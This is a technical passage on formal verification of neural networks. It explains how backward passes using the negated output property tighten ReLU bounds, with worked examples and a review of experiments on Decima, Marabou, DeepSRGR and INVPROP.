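because the most favourable value is now αl instead of 0. This fixes the neuron as inactive when s < α|w||l|. With pre-activation bounds of −2 and 2, weights of size 1 and α = 0.1, a slack below 2 is enough to fix an active phase, but an inactive phase needs a slack below 0.2. With α = 0.01 it would need a slack below 0.02.

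### Recovering inactive phases from shared inputs

Ordinary ReLUs can also become provably inactive once the calculation includes the earlier layers. Consider a second network with the same inputs and

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = 1 − x₁ − x₂, y = a₁ − a₂,

and let the negated property be y ≥ 1.5. The forward bounds put z₁ in [−2, 2] and z₂ in [−1, 3], so both neurons are unfixed. The interval bound on the output is U = 2 and the slack is 0.5.

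The last-layer rule gives a₁ ≥ 1.5 and a₂ ≤ 0.5. The first neuron is therefore active, with z₁ ≥ 1.5. The second neuron's phase is still not fixed, as expected from the limit on later-layer LPs. But the two neurons share their inputs, and z₂ = 1 − z₁, so z₂ ≤ −0.5 and the second neuron is inactive.

This query is satisfiable, since x₁ = x₂ = 1 gives y = 2. With both phases fixed, the output on any violating input is x₁ + x₂, so the violating inputs are exactly those with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. They fill 1/32 of the input region. One LP finds a counterexample without search.

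Verifiers differ in whether they can use the relation between z₁ and z₂.

| Calculation, given y ≥ 1.5 | Upper bound on z₂ |
|---|---|
| Forward bounds | 3 |
| LP from the hidden layer to the output | 0.5 |
| Tightening the input intervals, then a forward pass | 0 |
| LP over the whole network, with the original triangles | 0 |
| The same LP, with the first neuron fixed as active | −0.5 |

The forward-backward algorithm in the scheduler paper doesn't refine the input region, so its next forward pass would leave the second neuron unfixed. The MILP that follows includes the inputs and can find the neuron's phase. Albool and Shoukry carry their backward pass to the inputs. In this network, the same step raises the lower bounds on x₁ and x₂ to 0.5, and interval arithmetic then gives z₂ ≤ 0. This bound only just makes the neuron inactive, so rounding error would matter.

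Their backward pass ends by shrinking the input intervals again, using a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs. For the first network, the bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 gives x₁ ≥ 0.5, and a forward pass then gives z₁ ≥ −0.5. This is the same bound that the whole-network LP gives, obtained without solving an LP.

An example in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* shows how much the two directions can add to each other. The network has one input x in [−2, 2], two ReLUs with pre-activation values x and x + 1, and an output equal to the sum of the ReLUs. The output must lie between 1 and 1.02. For the neuron whose pre-activation value is x:

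- the constraints before the ReLU give [−2, 2],
- the constraints after it give an upper bound of 1.02 and no lower bound,
- all the constraints together give [0, 0.01].

The combined interval is more than 100 times narrower than the overlap of the other two. If x were negative, the first ReLU would output 0 and the second would output less than 1, so the sum would be too small. This argument works only because both neurons depend on x.

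The paper's derivation uses the exact ReLU. An LP over the whole network finds the upper bound of 0.01 immediately, but with triangles based on the forward bounds its lower bound is −1.2. A second LP with the narrower triangles gives a lower bound of about −0.014. This makes x + 1 at least 0.986, which fixes the other neuron as active. Further rounds bring the lower bound closer to 0 without reaching it, so repeated LPs never fix the first neuron's phase.

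### Carrying the constraint to earlier layers

The last-layer rule also works between hidden layers. Once the analysis has derived a bound z ≥ m that a later neuron satisfies on every violating input, it can treat that neuron as an output with t = m and apply the rule to the layer before it.

Suppose a later neuron has z = 2a₁ − a₂, with a₁ and a₂ both in [0, 1]. Its forward interval is [−1, 2]. If a violation requires z ≥ 0.5, the slack is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the rule gives a₁ ≥ 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25, so the neuron that outputs a₁ must be active. If the output constraint leaves the later neuron's interval at [−1, 2], the slack is 3 and the rule gives only a₁ ≥ −0.5, which is weaker than the known bound a₁ ≥ 0.

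An inactive neuron can be useful too. The condition z ≤ 0 is equivalent to −z ≥ 0, which reverses the signs of the weights, so neurons that feed the inactive neuron through negative weights may turn out to be active.

Each step backwards therefore depends on conditional bounds that are tighter than the forward bounds in the layer just analysed. If few of that layer's bounds improved, little information reaches the layer before it. A later-layer LP can do better than this rule by combining several weak constraints, but it also has to relax every unfixed ReLU between the neuron and the output. Both approaches should become weaker with distance from the output. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* also suggests restricting output constraints to layers near the output, but its reason is that the computation needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the depth.

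### Properties with several conditions

A negated property is conjunctive if a violation must satisfy all of its conditions, and disjunctive if satisfying any one of them is enough.

When a violation requires several output conditions to hold at once, the conditions together can fix a phase that none of them fixes alone. Let a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 2], and suppose a violation needs both a₁ ≥ a₂ and a₁ + a₂ ≥ 2. The first condition allows a₁ = 0 when a₂ = 0, and the second allows it when a₂ = 2. Adding the two conditions gives 2a₁ ≥ 2, so a₁ ≥ 1 and the first neuron is active. The last-layer rule misses this because it uses one condition at a time, but an LP finds it. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* says its method suits the YOLO object-detection benchmark because the negated property is a conjunction.

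Disjunctive conditions have the opposite effect. A digit classifier that should answer "7" can fail in nine ways, one for each wrong class. Suppose the forward bounds allow every wrong class to score up to 10 points less than class 7. One LP that covers all nine failures must include the nine outputs in which one wrong class ties with class 7 and the other eight are 10 points behind. An LP's feasible set is convex, so it must also include the average of these nine outputs, in which every wrong class is about 8.9 points behind and the network classifies the image correctly by a wide margin. Such a constraint excludes very little and will rarely tighten a hidden neuron's bounds.

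Extra neurons can express "or" exactly, but they don't remove the difficulty. For a condition on the larger of two scores, *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* adds a ReLU layer based on the identity

max(y₁, y₂) = max(y₁ − y₂, 0) + y₂.

The output constraint is then linear. But the new ReLU is usually unfixed, and because its relaxation is convex, it allows the same kind of average again. Splitting on the new ReLU removes the average, and amounts to treating the two cases separately.

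Handling each wrong class in a separate run avoids weakening its constraint. The verifier first uses forward bounds to discard wrong classes that can't reach the correct class's score, then runs a backward pass for each class that remains. If a neuron has the same phase in all the remaining cases, that phase is fixed for the whole query. This requires up to nine backward passes, each with its own LPs.

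### Node abstraction

The number of cases can be much larger for the Decima job scheduler. One property Wu and colleagues verify is strategy-proofness, meaning that users can't get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating how much work the jobs involve. Decima scores every computing stage that is ready to run and chooses the one with the highest score. A dishonest user therefore succeeds if any ready stage of their job outscores all the ready stages of the other jobs. This condition is an "or" with one case for each of the user's ready stages, and each case is an "and" over the competing stages.

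Node abstraction replaces several stages with one artificial stage. This removes the "or" and keeps the "and", so the backward pass can start from the single conjunctive condition that the artificial stage outscores every competitor.

Wu and colleagues restrict the artificial stage's embedding to a box of intervals, as a compromise between two extremes. If the embedding could take any value, the proof would almost certainly fail. Requiring it to equal one of the real embeddings would make the abstraction exact, but it would only move the "or" from the output to the embedding, without reducing the work.

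Even when the real intervals leave no gaps, the abstraction loses information. In the simplified example with stages 4, 5 and 6, the three real intervals cover [−2, 5], but the artificial embedding is a free variable that isn't linked to the job features that produced the real embeddings. The analysis can therefore pair an embedding of 5 with features for which no real stage has that embedding. When embeddings contain several numbers, the box also includes combinations of values that belong to no real stage.

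In the worst case, the joint proof keeps failing, and the algorithm has to check every stage individually after spending time on the failed attempts.

### Queries that should benefit

The last-layer rule can fix a neuron's phase only if the slack is smaller than that neuron's largest possible contribution, which is a demanding condition in a wide layer. If 50 unfixed neurons can each contribute at most 1 to the output, with no constant term or negative weights, then U = 50 and the rule fixes nothing until t exceeds 49. Real violations rarely need nearly all the neurons at their upper bounds. The rule should fix more neurons when a few unfixed ones have large weights, or when the input region is small enough that most neurons are already fixed and vary little. For other wide layers, a verifier will probably need an LP that includes relations between neurons.

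Loose forward bounds leave more for a backward pass to improve, but whether it can improve them depends on which neurons have the loose bounds. In the first network, suppose the forward pass had given a₁ an upper bound of 3 instead of 2. The slack would rise from 1.5 to 2.5, and the rule would still give a₁ ≥ 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If the looser bound were on a₂ instead, the rule would give a₁ ≥ 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the phase of a₁ would stay open. A neuron's new lower bound depends on how tight the other neurons' bounds are, so a backward pass can correct a few loose bounds more easily than a whole layer of them.

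Layers near the output should gain the most, because forward bounds tend to be loosest there and the output constraint has passed through the fewest relaxations. The best candidates are therefore queries where forward analysis narrowly fails to prove the property and the property's negation is a conjunction. A classifier query can also qualify if only a few wrong classes are left to rule out and each is handled in its own run.

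An output constraint helps with a satisfiable query when the violations occupy a small part of the input region, as in the second network. When violations are common, many neurons will be active on some of them and inactive on others, so even exact conditional bounds cannot fix those neurons' phases.

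## Experiments with the backward pass switched on and off

On networks small enough to work through by hand, a backward pass can fix phases and prove properties that forward bounds leave undecided. Whether it saves time on a real network depends on how often forward analysis narrowly fails, which must be measured. The most direct test is to run one verifier on the same queries with and without the pass. Wu and colleagues did this on the Decima job scheduler and two image classifiers, and found a large benefit. In May 2026 Shmuel and Katz published results that allow a similar comparison inside Marabou, and these show almost no benefit.

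### The scheduler queries

The 298 scheduler queries test whether a user can get a job scheduled first by overstating how much work it involves. For each stage that is ready to run, the user may raise the total duration and the number of tasks up to 20-fold, as long as the average task duration doesn't fall. All other inputs keep their true values. These queries therefore vary a few inputs by a large amount, whereas a typical image query varies hundreds of pixels slightly.

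Wu and colleagues looked for hard queries. They simulated workloads, picked moments when Decima gave its two highest-ranked jobs similar scores, and treated the owner of the second-ranked job as the dishonest user. The results therefore come from near-ties and may not hold for typical scheduling decisions.

Of the queries, 66 involve five jobs and 232 involve ten, with medians of 5,845 and 10,997 Leaky ReLUs across Decima's 140 layers. Each run had 32 threads, 128 GB of memory and a one-hour limit. There were three setups:

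- forward only, which computes DeepPoly bounds,
- one round, which adds a backward pass and a second forward pass,
- convergence, which repeats the rounds until one fixes no new phase.

If the bounds don't settle the query, each setup passes them to Gurobi, which solves the query as a MILP. The MILP contains the negated property in all three setups, so the experiment measures only the effect of also using it to compute bounds. The forward-only setup is equivalent to the best complete configuration of ERAN, an established verifier. Wu and colleagues didn't test other existing tools because, to their knowledge, none could handle Decima's architecture without much extra programming.

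| | Forward only | One round | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, five jobs (of 66) | 26 | 46 | 49 |
| Solved, ten jobs (of 232) | 207 | 224 | 226 |
| Total hours, counting each timeout as one hour | 87 | 49 | 54 |

Forward analysis left 40 five-job queries and 25 ten-job queries unsolved, and one round reduced these to 20 and 8. That means one round solved 77% more five-job queries than forward analysis but only 8% more ten-job queries, mainly because forward analysis had already solved 89% of the ten-job queries. Forward analysis solved only 39% of the five-job queries, even though their networks are about half as large, so network size doesn't explain which queries were hard.

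Further rounds help much less. Running rounds until convergence solved five more queries than running one round, but the mean time for a solved ten-job query rose from 206 to 324 seconds. Solving harder queries can raise this mean, but that explains only part of the increase. The two additional ten-job queries solved can have added at most two hours to the total solving time, which grew by about seven and a half hours.

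The last row of the table avoids this problem by including the unsolved queries. It is recalculated from the published totals, counting each timeout as one hour. By this measure, both backward setups take far less time than forward analysis, and running one round takes slightly less time than running to convergence.

The ranking of the setups depends on the time limit. Wu and colleagues found that forward analysis was faster on some easy queries, which don't need the LPs. The backward setups were clearly better with limits above about 100 seconds, and running to convergence overtook running one round above about 1,000 seconds. Given two hours for each of the 23 queries still unsolved, running to convergence solved four and running one round solved one. Wu and colleagues recommend running to convergence when computing time is not a concern.

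Most of the solved queries ended in a proof, but the exact number is uncertain because the paper's counts of 257 proved, 20 disproved and 28 unknown add up to 305, seven more than the number of queries. The paper also doesn't report proofs and counterexamples separately for each setup, so the results can't show whether the backward pass helps to find counterexamples.

### Node abstraction and sequences of decisions

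The other scheduler experiments used the forward-backward analysis and varied other parts of the verifier. Node abstraction, which checks several stages of a job through one artificial stage, mainly saved time. On the 66 ten-job queries with at least four ready stages in the dishonest user's job, convergence solved every query with or without node abstraction, which roughly halved the total time. On the 26 five-job queries that met the same condition, node abstraction raised the number solved from 18 to 19. Most queries ran two to four times faster, but two ran no faster or became slower because the joint proofs kept failing.

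Wu and colleagues also verified sequences of five scheduling decisions, always with the backward pass on. Encoding the whole network again for every decision took an average of 3,582 seconds per query, with timeouts counted as two hours. Reusing the parts that hadn't changed reduced the average to 1,129 seconds. On 30 of the starting states, they checked whether a dishonest user could get a job scheduled within five decisions, and obtained 22 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

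### Runs without a complete solver

In the main experiment, Gurobi can solve a query even when the bounds are weak. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without Gurobi, so a query counted as solved only if the bounds alone proved the property.

The scheduler experiments used a permitted overstatement of 8-fold, reduced from 20-fold. Above that limit, bounds alone usually failed to prove the property, and below 1.5-fold, forward bounds could already prove most queries. The 8-fold limit lies between these extremes, where a backward pass can help most, so the size of the gain depends partly on this choice.

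They also trained two MNIST classifiers with Leaky ReLUs, one with five hidden layers of 100 neurons and one with eight. Both were trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. Each query was to determine whether changing each pixel by at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change the classification. They tested each network on the first 100 images it classified correctly.

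| Proved by bounds alone | Forward only | One round | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler, five jobs (of 66) | 0 | 22 | 25 |
| Scheduler, ten jobs (of 232) | 0 | 83 | 94 |
| MNIST, five hidden layers (of 100) | 31 | 52 | 56 |
| MNIST, eight hidden layers (of 100) | 24 | 43 | 46 |

These experiments are the strongest evidence for the backward pass. Forward bounds alone proved none of the scheduler queries, and adding one round of the backward pass proved 105. The MNIST results show that the benefit isn't limited to very deep networks or to unusual properties such as the scheduler's. The extra time was also small. On the five-layer classifier, running the backward pass to convergence raised the mean time for a proved query from about 1 second to 2.4 seconds.

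Further rounds helped more here than in the main experiment. Running rounds until convergence proved 13% more scheduler queries than running one round, compared with 2% more solved when Gurobi was available. This is probably because Gurobi can finish many of the queries that one round leaves open, so further rounds more often change the solving time than the result.

Even without Gurobi, the comparison changes two things at once. The forward pass uses DeepPoly, which keeps one lower line for each activation, while the backward pass solves LPs with the full triangle. Part of the gain could come from this tighter relaxation, and the experiment has no control to rule that out. Such a control would run the same LPs without the negated property, or compute the forward bounds with LPs as well. LPs alone seem unlikely to explain the whole gain, because a backward LP without the negated property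 adds little information to the intervals that the forward pass has already found.

### Partial multi-neuron relaxation

Shmuel and Katz use a backward pass as one component of a larger method in Marabou. A triangle relaxation treats every neuron separately, so it allows combinations of values that the neurons can't reach together. A multi-neuron relaxation excludes some of these combinations with inequalities that involve several neurons at once. Generating such inequalities for the whole network takes a long time, so their method, partial multi-neuron relaxation, does it for only two or three neurons:

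1. DeepPoly bounds every neuron.
2. A scoring rule picks a layer and the two or three unfixed neurons in it whose phases appear to affect the output bounds most.
3. The method generates inequalities that link these neurons, using an optimization procedure adapted from INVPROP, the algorithm in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*. To tighten an inequality, it considers every combination of the neurons' phases and keeps the loosest result, which is valid for all of them.
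4. A forward-backward analysis tightens all the neurons' intervals with LPs that include the new inequalities.

For d neurons there are 3^d − 2d − 1 ways to combine them in an inequality, which gives 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Because of this growth, the experiments combine at most three neurons.

The last step runs a modified version of the algorithm from the scheduler paper. In the forward pass, the LP for a neuron includes constraints on that neuron's layer and earlier layers. In the backward pass, the LP includes constraints on that layer and later ones, so it also includes the negated property. The four steps repeat until the last step changes no interval, up to ten times. Marabou then starts its search and uses ordinary DeepPoly to update the bounds after each case split.

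Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries with this method and 202 with DeepPoly as the initial analysis. The mean time for a solved query fell from 751 to 619 seconds. Generating inequalities for nearly all neurons took so long that Marabou solved only 94 queries.

These results don't isolate the effect of the output constraint. Compared with DeepPoly, the new method adds multi-neuron inequalities, LPs in the forward pass, a separate adjustment of the relaxation lines, and a backward pass. Any of these could account for the improvement.

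In the paper's worked example, the last hidden layer has two ReLUs with z₁ in [−1, 7] and z₂ in [−5, 7]. The output is y = 26.1 − a₁ − 3a₂, and the negated property is y < 0. DeepPoly gives a lower bound of −0.15 on y, which is just too low to prove the property. The multi-neuron inequalities raise the bound to 0.1, which proves it.

A hand calculation shows that the output constraint would also have been enough without those inequalities. A violation needs a₁ + 3a₂ > 26.1, and the largest value the intervals allow is 7 + 21 = 28, so the slack is 1.9. The last-layer rule gives a₁ ≥ 7 − 1.9 = 5.1 and a₂ ≥ 7 − 1.9/3, or about 6.4. Both neurons are therefore active, and a₁ and a₂ can be replaced by z₁ and z₂. In terms of the first hidden layer's outputs, h₁ in [0, 2], h₂ in [0, 5] and h₃ in [0, 1], the network has

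z₁ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ and z₂ = 2 − h₁ + h₂ − 5h₃,

so on any violating input

y = 20.1 + 2h₁ − 4h₂ + 16h₃ ≥ 20.1 − 20 = 0.1.

This contradicts y < 0. Each technique reaches the same bound on its own, so a proof by the combined method doesn't show which of them was necessary.

### The plain backward pass inside Marabou

An appendix to the same paper comes closer to an on/off test. Shmuel and Katz reran all 344 queries using plain forward-backward analysis, without multi-neuron inequalities, in place of their method. They compare the results with those of their own method, but the results can also be compared with DeepPoly's. All the networks classify MNIST digits, and the time limit was 14,100 seconds (nearly four hours).

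| Network (queries) | DeepPoly | Forward-backward | Partial multi-neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 (100) | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 (100) | 33 | 33 | 98 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 (36) | 26 | 27 | 29 |
| ReLU, sign and max (36) | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax (36) | 10 | 10 | 29 |
| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid and ReLU (36) | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Total (344) | 202 | 194 | 301 |

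(For the first four networks together, the paper's text gives 156 queries solved with DeepPoly. Its table gives 174, which agrees with the total of 202.)

With the plain backward pass, Marabou solved one more query than with DeepPoly on the 14-layer network, nine fewer on the network with sign and max functions, and the same number on the other four. The loss of nine is probably less serious than it looks. The nine queries that Marabou still solved on that network took about 2 seconds each. If DeepPoly was equally fast on those, its other nine must have averaged about 13,500 seconds to produce the reported mean. That average is within 5% of the time limit, so a small slowdown could have pushed them past it.

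The lack of any gain needs explaining, especially on the eight-layer Leaky ReLU network. Shmuel and Katz say that they took the five-layer and eight-layer queries from the scheduler paper. In that paper, forward-backward analysis proved 46 of the 100 eight-layer queries from bounds alone, in a few seconds each. Marabou solved only 33, even with a complete search and nearly four hours per query. A complete solver that starts from the same bounds should solve at least the same 46.

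The queries or the implementation must therefore differ in some way that neither paper explains. The difference may be in the property being verified. Shmuel and Katz define robustness as every output staying within a fixed distance of its original value, and they assume that each query has been rewritten to have a single output. If their implementation does this by combining several kinds of violation into one constraint, the constraint would exclude very little, for the same reason that one LP covering nine wrong classes does. The computers differ too, with two cores and 4 GB of memory in place of 32 threads and 128 GB. That could slow the LPs, but it doesn't readily explain why hours weren't enough for proofs that had taken seconds.

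Marabou's baseline may also be stronger in one respect, because its preprocessor can propagate bounds from the output property. If this step was active in these runs, the DeepPoly column already includes some backward reasoning, and the comparison measures only what the LPs add. That could reduce the gain from the backward pass, but it can't explain the 13 missing proofs.

On the eight-layer network, partial multi-neuron relaxation solved 98 queries against 33, but the backward pass by itself wasn't responsible for that success. Neither was the choice of neurons, since picking them at random also solved 98. Over all six networks, random choice solved 273 queries, still far more than DeepPoly. Repeating the four steps made little difference, raising the number of solved queries from 298 with at most one repetition to 301 with up to ten.

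### Ordinary ReLUs and the number of fixed phases

All the networks in the scheduler paper use Leaky ReLUs. A backward pass can rarely show that an ordinary ReLU is inactive, so the gains on Decima and the two MNIST classifiers may be larger than the method would achieve on ordinary ReLU networks.

Three of the networks in the Marabou comparison contain ordinary ReLUs, and the plain backward pass didn't increase the number of queries solved on any of them. This result is expected from the argument about inactive phases but supports it only weakly, because each of these networks also contains other activation functions, and the pass hardly helped on the pure Leaky ReLU networks in the same experiment.

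The performance tests in *Marabou 2.0* don't isolate the effect of the backward pass. Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. But they ran it without external solvers, which the forward-backward analysis needs, so the backward pass can't have contributed to the speed-up. Marabou also came second in the 2023 international verification competition, solving 594 queries to the winner's 721, but that result doesn't separate the effects of its seven bound analyses.

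Neither the scheduler paper nor the work on partial multi-neuron relaxation reports how many phases the backward pass fixed. The number of solved queries is a poor substitute, because a proof may need no fixed phases, and a pass could fix thousands of phases and still leave a query unsolved if the remaining neurons require too many case splits.

Wu and colleagues must have tracked the phases in some form, because their convergence rule depends on them, but the number of rounds doesn't show how many neurons were fixed. Counts of the unfixed neurons in each layer, before and after each pass, would show whether the effect is concentrated near the output, as the hand calculations suggest. The same counts for Marabou's eight-layer runs would show whether the backward pass had tightened the bounds at all, which would help to find the source of the discrepancy with the scheduler paper.

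## Output constraints through dual optimization

A full backward pass on a network like Decima can require solving tens of thousands of LPs. INVPROP, a 2023 algorithm, uses the output constraint without an LP solver. It attaches a multiplier to the constraint and improves the multiplier step by step through gradient ascent, which runs well on a graphics processor (GPU). DeepSRGR, an earlier method, does use an LP solver. Its results include the number of phases it fixed, which is missing from the scheduler and Marabou experiments.

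### DeepSRGR

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced DeepSRGR in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*. DeepSRGR is used when DeepPoly fails to prove that a ReLU classifier always gives the correct class. For each wrong class not yet ruled out, it adds to DeepPoly's constraints the condition that this class scores at least as high as the correct one. It then runs the following loop.

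1. Check with an LP whether any solution remains. If none does, rule out this class and move to the next.
2. Otherwise, minimize and maximize every input and every unfixed neuron's pre-activation value under the same constraints.
3. Record the phases that the new bounds fix.
4. Run DeepPoly again from the narrower input intervals, keeping the new bounds and phases, and return to step 1.

DeepSRGR runs its loop for at most five rounds on each class. If it rules the class out, it can add "the correct class beats this one" to the constraints for the remaining classes, so it starts with the classes that look easiest to rule out.

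Unlike the backward pass in the scheduler paper, these LPs contain the whole network and also shrink the input region. In an example by Yang and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs have

z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5.

The property is a₂ > a₁. The second neuron is always active, since z₂ is at least 0.5, but DeepPoly only gives a₂ − a₁ ≥ −0.5. With the violation a₂ ≤ a₁ as an extra constraint, the LPs narrow x₁ to [−1, 0], x₂ to [−1, −2/3] and z₁ from [−2, 2] to [−1/3, 1]. A second DeepPoly run then gives a₂ − a₁ ≥ 0.25, which proves the property even though the first neuron's phase is still open. (The exact ReLU rule is quicker here. A violation needs a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ 0.5, so the first neuron is active and a₂ − a₁ = 2x₂ + 2.5 ≥ 0.5.)

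The preprint shrinks the set of violations further by considering only ties. If the network classifies the original image correctly and another image in the region incorrectly, the correct class must tie for first place somewhere on the line between them. The constraint "at least as high" can therefore become "equal". The resulting bounds hold only for ties, so they may exclude other counterexamples.

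### How many phases DeepSRGR fixed

Yang and colleagues took three images for each of seven MNIST networks and searched for the largest pixel change that DeepPoly and DeepSRGR could each verify. DeepSRGR's limit was 10% to 38% higher than DeepPoly's. At that limit, they measured the share of DeepPoly's unfixed neurons that DeepSRGR fixed. For the wrong class with the most fixed neurons, this share ranged from 23% to 93%, and it was 1,269 out of 1,371 on one image for a network with six layers of 500 neurons.

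These very high shares come from queries that DeepSRGR proved. No violating input exists for such queries, so the intervals can keep shrinking until one is empty, and many phases become fixed as the intervals shrink.

A second experiment supports this reading. Yang and colleagues took 15 queries that DeepSRGR had failed to prove on a network with three layers of 100 neurons, and allowed up to 50 rounds instead of five. The extra rounds ruled out 13 more wrong classes and proved two more queries. In the 13 cases it newly ruled out, DeepSRGR fixed an average of 103 neurons, nearly half of them in the last round. In another 13 cases, which were still open after 50 rounds, it fixed an average of 8.5. A complete solver would need to handle only the open cases, so the average of 8.5 is a better guide to how much branching the bounds could save.

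The LPs also take a long time. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, DeepPoly left between 877 and 987 neurons unfixed on the three test images. Together with the 784 pixels, that makes about 3,400 LPs per round for each wrong class. On a larger set of queries for this network, DeepSRGR took 8,960 seconds on average and 17 hours in the worst case, on a server running up to 96 processes. A DeepPoly run took at most 100 seconds. Yang and colleagues ignored floating-point error because LP methods that account for it were too slow for their experiments.

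### Replacing the solver with a multiplier

In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues write the negated property as

Hf(x) + d ≤ 0,

where f(x) is the network's output and each row of H, with its entry in d, describes one linear condition. Suppose we want a lower bound on a hidden neuron's value v(x) over all violating inputs. INVPROP chooses a multiplier γ ≥ 0 for each condition and looks for the minimum of

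v(x) + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d)

over the whole input region, including inputs that don't violate the property.

On a violating input, Hf(x) + d is zero or negative, so the extra term cannot raise the sum above v(x). The minimum of the sum is therefore a correct lower bound on v(x) for all violating inputs, for every γ ≥ 0. With γ = 0, the extra term disappears and the result is an ordinary forward bound. A larger γ penalizes inputs that don't violate the property, which can raise the minimum.

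The last layer of the small network from earlier shows the effect. The output is y = a₁ + a₂, with a₁ and a₂ in [0, 2], and a violation requires y ≥ 2.5, or 2.5 − a₁ − a₂ ≤ 0. To bound a₁ from below, INVPROP would minimize

a₁ + γ(2.5 − a₁ − a₂) = 2.5γ + (1 − γ)a₁ − γa₂.

For γ between 0 and 1, the minimum is at a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 2, which gives a bound of 0.5γ. This bound rises from 0 (the forward bound) at γ = 0 to 0.5 (the backward LP bound) at γ = 1. Above γ = 1, the coefficient of a₁ is negative, so the minimum moves to a₁ = 2 and the bound becomes 2 − 1.5γ, which falls as γ increases.

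A poor choice of γ loosens the bound but, apart from rounding error, never makes it unsound. The optimizer can therefore stop at any point and keep the best bound it has found.

### The recursion through the layers

In a network with several layers, minimizing the sum exactly would be as hard as the original query. INVPROP therefore uses the triangle relaxation for every unfixed ReLU and works with the dual of the resulting LP. In the dual, each constraint has a multiplier, and each valid choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the LP's minimum. Kotha and colleagues eliminate most of these multipliers algebraically. What remains is γ and, for each unfixed neuron, a number α between 0 and 1, which is the slope of a lower line a ≥ αz. (This α has nothing to do with the slope of a Leaky ReLU.)

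The calculation runs from the output to the input. First, INVPROP folds H and d into the final layer, so that a violation means that the final values are at most 0. It sets ν = −γ at the final layer. To move back a layer, it multiplies by the weights:

ν̂ⱼ = Σₖ νₖWₖⱼ,

where k runs over the neurons in the next layer and Wₖⱼ is the weight from neuron j to neuron k. It then passes each ν̂ⱼ through the ReLU by multiplying it by the slope of a line:

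- for an active neuron, νⱼ = ν̂ⱼ − cⱼ,
- for an inactive neuron, νⱼ = −cⱼ,
- for an unfixed neuron with ν̂ⱼ ≥ 0, νⱼ = ν̂ⱼu/(u − l) − cⱼ,
- for an unfixed neuron with ν̂ⱼ < 0, νⱼ = αν̂ⱼ − cⱼ.

Here l and u are the neuron's current bounds, and cⱼ is 1 for the neuron whose lower bound we want and 0 for all others. At the input layer, each input k has the coefficient rₖ = cₖ − ΣⱼνⱼWⱼₖ. The lower bound is

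g(α, γ) = Σₖ min(rₖlₖ, rₖuₖ) − Σνb + Σν̂ⱼul/(u − l).

In the first sum, each input takes the endpoint of its interval that gives the lower value. The second sum covers the constant b of every neuron in the network, and the third covers the unfixed neurons with positive ν̂ⱼ. Theorem 1 in the paper states this result for linear functions of the inputs, and Theorem 2 extends it to hidden neurons.

We can check the formula on z₁ in the small network, where z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The folded final layer is 2.5 − a₁ − a₂, so both hidden neurons have ν̂ = γ. With bounds of −2 and 2, the upper line has slope 1/2, which gives ν₁ = γ/2 − 1 and ν₂ = γ/2. The input coefficients are then 1 − γ and 1, and the formula gives

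g = γ/2 − 1 − |1 − γ|.

At γ = 0 this is −2, the forward bound. At γ = 1 it reaches its maximum of −0.5, the same bound that the LP over the whole network gave. With the same intervals, the best choice of α and γ always matches the LP's optimum.

A second round completes the proof. By symmetry, z₂ also has a lower bound of −0.5, and with the narrower triangles the formula becomes

g = 1.7γ − 1 − |1.6γ − 1|,

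which equals 0.1γ once γ is at least 0.625. The bound now grows without limit. At γ = 21 it requires z₁ ≥ 2.1 on every violating input, but z₁ never exceeds 2, so no violating input exists.

### Why every layer needs several visits

INVPROP starts by computing forward bounds, first with intervals and then with DeepPoly-style back-substitution. It initializes every α to 0.5 and every γ to 0.025. Then it works through the layers from the last hidden layer to the input, using gradient ascent to tighten the lower and upper bounds. After each step, it clips every α to [0, 1] and sets any negative γ to 0. Each bound has its own α and γ, and the GPU can improve all the bounds in a layer at the same time.

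Tightening bounds with an output constraint takes more than one pass through the network. Ordinary forward bounds depend only on earlier layers, so a verifier can finish one layer before it starts the next. With an output constraint, a neuron's bounds also depend on the triangles in later layers, whose sizes depend on bounds in earlier layers. Tightening one neuron's bounds can therefore help tighten any other's. On a control problem described below, Kotha and colleagues found that repeated passes reduced the total width of one hidden layer's intervals by two orders of magnitude and shrank the estimated region of violating inputs by four orders of magnitude.

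Each pass that refines all the layers takes time proportional to the square of the network's depth, because each of the L layers needs its own calculation and each calculation runs through all L layers. Kotha and colleagues contrast this with ordinary forward verification, where they say time grows linearly with depth. That comparison holds for a verifier that keeps its hidden-neuron bounds fixed, but one that computes them by substituting back to the input from every layer also takes quadratic time.

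### Results on robustness queries

Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN, a GPU verifier that combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound. They tested it on four MNIST networks from the DeepSRGR experiments, with 50 queries per network and a limit of five minutes per query. INVPROP tightened the bounds in every layer except the input. The table gives the number of verified queries, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

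| ReLU network | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 | 35 (781) | 45 (7.4) | 45 (6.4) |
| 6 layers of 100 | 31 (1,689) | 38 (6.7) | 39 (8.7) |
| 6 layers of 200 | 31, or 25 in the original (6,178) | 29 (5.4) | 30 (1.0) |
| 9 layers of 200 | 36 (8,960) | 37 (3.2) | 40 (1.9) |

Kotha and colleagues probably miscopied the DeepSRGR figure for the third network. They give 31, but Yang and colleagues report 25 in both the preprint and the published version of *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*. If 25 is correct, α,β-CROWN verifies more queries than DeepSRGR on all four networks even without INVPROP.

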